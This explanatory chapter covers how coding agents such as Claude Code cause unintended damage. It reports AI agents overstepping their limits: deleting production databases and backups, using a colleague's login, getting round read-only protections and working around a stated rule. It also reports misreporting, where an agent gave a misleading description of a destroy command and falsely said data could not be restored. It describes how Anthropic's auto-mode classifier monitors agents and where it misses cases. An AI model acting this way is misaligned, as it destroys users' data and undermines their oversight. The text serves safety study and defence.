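The walking robot could issue every motor command but had to discover which sequences were useful. A language model using a computer has less to discover, because its training text covers most of the commands that people use. In a coding agent, the model repeatedly writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI work this way, often on the user's own machine with access to their files and accounts.

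### Three tools and 10⁵⁰⁰ strings

A language-model agent may have only three tools, "run command", "edit file" and "open page", but each accepts free text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it can write 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ different strings of 100 tokens. The robot with four motor commands could issue only about 10³⁰ different sequences in 50 steps.

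Almost all of these strings are nonsense and produce only an error message. But the ones that work include complete programs, so "run command" covers nearly everything the computer can do under that user's account. This makes the command line a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense. As with the mug over the stairwell, the effect also depends on where the agent issues the command. Deleting a folder called "build" may remove files that a compiler can regenerate in a minute, or an architect's only copy of some drawings.

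Nobody writes down the preconditions and effects of shell commands for the agent. A designer could read a STRIPS delete list and correct it, but a language model's expectations about a command are spread through its network. People see them only if the model writes them out. So when an agent breaks something, it is hard to tell whether the agent failed to predict the damage or predicted it and went ahead.

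It still helps to add the neglected fact to the goal and run the agent again, the test that distinguished the pink sheets case from the cold shower case. But if the damage continues, the language model may be missing an effect, or it may have read the restriction, understood it and broken it anyway, which a classical planner would not do.

### A deletion the user had ruled out

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) gives a detailed first-hand account of one failure. Alexey Grigorev ran an online course platform whose database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

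Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, called a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything in that record. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He put them in the same setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then came about in five steps:

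1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated everything as missing and started building it all again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He told the agent to use AWS's own command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
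4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool and would run Terraform's destroy command instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it.

The command deleted the platform's database, private network, servers and load balancers. It also deleted the automatic backups, which he hadn't expected. He paid for faster support, and AWS found a backup that he couldn't see from his account. The database was back 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

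The agent used a listed tool, "run command", and Grigorev had adequately specified his goal by asking it to delete only the duplicates. In effect, this was one of Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints. The constraint failed for the same reason as the one on the softbot's tape: the agent's explanation of the destroy command left out an effect. That effect depended on which state file was in place, and the same command run a little earlier would presumably have removed only the duplicates.

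Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the destroy command became dangerous only when the old, accurate state file arrived.

He then made several changes:

- He moved the state file to shared online storage, so that Terraform has the same record on every computer.
- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.
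- He set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, in storage that keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
- Every night, an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it answers a simple query.
- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

The first change removes the condition that started this accident. Deletion protection also covers accidents he hasn't imagined, because it blocks deletion whatever the cause, although he points out that someone can still switch it off from the command line.

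### A token that could do more than its owner knew

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, through an action that nobody at the company knew was available. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, it used the token to send the cloud provider, Railway, a single request that deleted the database and its backups, leading to a 30-hour outage.

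The Daily WTF quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and had "no idea" that it could also delete stored data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the token had access to the whole account and that, although narrower tokens existed, the process for creating one didn't make it obvious which to choose.

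The company was in the same position as the garden robot's owner, who didn't know the robot could fly. If the company's staff had listed everything they thought the agent might do with that token, they wouldn't have included deleting the database.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two causes of such incidents. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes steps that the user wouldn't approve, while an agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect. In incidents from the company's internal log, one agent deleted code branches from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a production database. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI all reported in 2026 that their models sometimes went beyond what users had asked for or authorised (Lim and Neo, 2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings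 with continuation audits*).

### How often agents go too far

Researchers have measured this behaviour in several ways, and the rates depend heavily on the situations they chose.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 90 tasks on a virtual desktop computer. In a third of the tasks, the harm lies in the context, as when a user asks the agent to share meeting notes that also contain private notes. Another third leave out an important detail. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name, without reading the contents, and deleted all the files. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

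Another language model used the agent's reasoning and actions in each run to judge whether the agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it fully carried it out. On average, the agents set out to do it in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3 per cent. The gap is partly due to a lack of skill. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, set out to do it in 88.8 per cent of tasks but fully carried it out in only 17.7 per cent.

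The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.75 per cent of 48 runs, all by the same model. But the researchers had used pilot runs to refine the tasks until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8 per cent isn't the chance that an ordinary request will go wrong. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Some of these failures were not caused by an unmodelled side effect. In one case, a user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The agent wrote that this setting was insecure and named a safer one, but then applied the insecure one.

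Later benchmarks also use harmless instructions. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the harm becomes apparent only as the agent carries out the task. *SEAM* (2026) uses everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can recognise only by combining two harmless facts.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested ordinary programming requests that an agent could complete without overstepping. Let A be the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if:

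action ∉ A, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the login details for the live database. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, completed the task by removing the rubbish, but it also deleted the other three files.

For each scenario, Qu and colleagues defined "traps" in advance, such as deleting that backup, and used a program rather than a language model to check the logs and files for them. They ran 500 scenarios on four products, for about 7,500 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs that triggered at least one trap, for the three models they tried in every product.

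| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 69.9 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 71.6 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 74.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands, and the other two models also overstepped least in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands asking before it continues, which didn't reduce the share of tasks completed. However, the products differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

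A person rechecked 50 of the runs and found that the program had missed no overeager ones, but that 24 per cent of those it flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the 24 types of scenario. That type was also among the most frequently flagged in the three more permissive products, so their true rates of overeager runs are probably somewhat lower than reported. But the traps are themselves a closed list, so an agent that did damage nobody had anticipated would pass. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where somebody can list the boundaries before the run.

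Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway, and had a second model continue it by writing the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands. They did this in three situations, with three recent models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
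| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting files | 6–31% |
| A file that the agent needs to edit is read-only | Removing or getting round the protection | 87–94% |

Most of this was mild, with the models averaging between 1.4 and 1.5 on a 10-point scale, starting at 1, for how far the agent overstepped and how much it mattered. The rate for the colleague's login is low partly because in some runs the agent never came across it. A language model also did the judging here. A person rechecked 30 verdicts and agreed with every one they could decide about the logins and the read-only files, and with seven out of ten about the questions.

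There isn't much other evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper that measures unrequested actions on authorised tasks, and the survey's description of that paper matches the study by Qu and colleagues.

### Writing down the scope

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent what it may and may not touch. This addresses effects that the agent can predict but that its goal does not cover.

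Lim and Neo in effect ran the laundry test by repeating those 100 runs with a project rule that read-only files must stay as they are. They added the rule because an agent might reasonably take a read-only file for a mistake that it should fix. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never overstepped. Both could evidently avoid it, but the original request hadn't given them a clear enough reason to.

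Kimi K3 still overstepped in 13 of the 100 runs. In one, it described the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for ways around it. In another, it tried to remove the protection, then reread the rule and put the change in a different file that the rule didn't cover. That is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy, although the user might have been happy with the result.

Qu and colleagues tested agents on 76 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. In Claude Code, the statement reduced the overeager rate from 17.1 per cent to zero for GLM-4.6, from 21.1 to 3.9 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 15.8 to 3.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. They suspect that agents match their actions to the wording of the statement and do little to infer for themselves what is authorised.

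The benefit may be smaller in everyday use. When Qu and colleagues also varied the style of the request, the clutter in the folder and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

General advice to be careful has less effect than a specific rule. When Shayegani and colleagues told models to pause before each step and consider the context, Claude Opus 4's rate of undesirable intentions fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4 to 44.4. Most of the other models improved less.

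Grigorev had stated his scope clearly, but a statement of scope can't make an agent predict an effect it would otherwise miss. If the statement names an outcome ("don't delete any stored data") instead of a command, it can cover actions that its author hasn't thought of, but the agent still has to recognise which commands would produce that outcome.

### Lists of permitted commands

Many products let the user list commands that the agent may run without asking. Anything else needs approval, which protects the user against actions they didn't anticipate. If the user forgets to list a harmless command, the only consequence is an interruption.

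This works only if each entry is narrow. Permission to run a code formatter is narrow, but permission to run Python allows any program that the agent can write in it, so a list with that single entry doesn't exclude much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written some rule of this kind by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice".

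Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, ignores permission rules that appear on a list of overly broad ones. The engineers concede that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". A missing entry is more dangerous here than in a list of permitted commands, because the agent can use the overlooked rule to run commands without review.

Access tokens are also lists of permitted actions. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where the holder can act, for example to a single project. That would keep an agent away from other projects, but a company that wants an agent to manage a project's domains and never delete the project's data also needs to limit what the token can do there.

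A permission list doesn't fix a model that leaves out a side effect. If "terraform destroy" had been on Grigorev's list because he used it to clean up test systems, the agent could have run it that night without asking. The case for narrow lists rests mainly on this kind of reasoning and on incidents. The studies above didn't test narrow lists separately.

### Asking before acting

Asking the user for confirmation could in principle close all three gaps, since the user may know about an action, an effect or a preference that the agent has missed. But this works only if the user reads the question and knows what the agent missed.

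Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how they would respond to a dangerous one. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

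Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews the actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and allowed only 6 that a person had stopped. Both the classifier and the human reviewers allowed another 110, or about 10 per cent of the commands.

These figures come from a company testing its own product, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that asking more often makes each answer less reliable.

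The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It does less well on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier shouldn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

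The classifier also doesn't receive the output of commands, so it can lack a fact that determines what the next command will do. In Grigorev's case, its input could have shown the agent unpacking an archive, but not what the state file inside recorded. Anthropic has since fixed one problem of this type. Before a command that might discard unsaved changes to code, the classifier now receives a report of which changes are unsaved. In planning terms, the engineers added a fluent after realising that the classifier needed it.

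The information shown to the user also matters. Grigorev had a chance to object to the destroy command but let it run because the agent's description sounded right. Earlier that evening, he had realised something was wrong when he saw Terraform's list of the resources it was about to create. A list of predicted changes can reveal effects that aren't apparent from the command's name. Claude Code users also reject 39 per cent of the plans submitted for their approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, though they may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety.

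### Making damage reversible

If people can undo whatever the agent does, designers don't have to predict it. This guards against actions the designers didn't list, unmodelled effects, and effects the agent predicted but that its goal didn't cover.

Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but deletion requests sent by a program took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway recovered the customer's data and applied the same delay to requests from programs.

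Replit, another company that offers coding agents, made similar changes after its agent deleted data from a customer's production database in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent only plans. The agent had told the customer that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

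The evidence here consists of incidents, but they suggest that a backup gives little protection against an agent whose commands can delete it. When Grigorev and PocketOS lost their databases, they could no longer see their backups either, because the same command affected both. They depended on their providers to get the data back. Grigorev's nightly test addresses another weakness, that a backup may exist and still not work.

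Researchers use the same protection when they run dangerous tests in a virtual machine. Some agents in Shayegani and colleagues' study tried so hard to create the impossible partition that the machine would no longer start, but the machine was only simulated. Anthropic notes that isolating an agent this way is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, and that the isolation breaks whenever a task needs the network or the rest of the computer.

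A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours, and customers who lost a day of service don't get it back when the data is restored. Nobody can undo the publication of a secret. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is therefore designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or passwords to outside services. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
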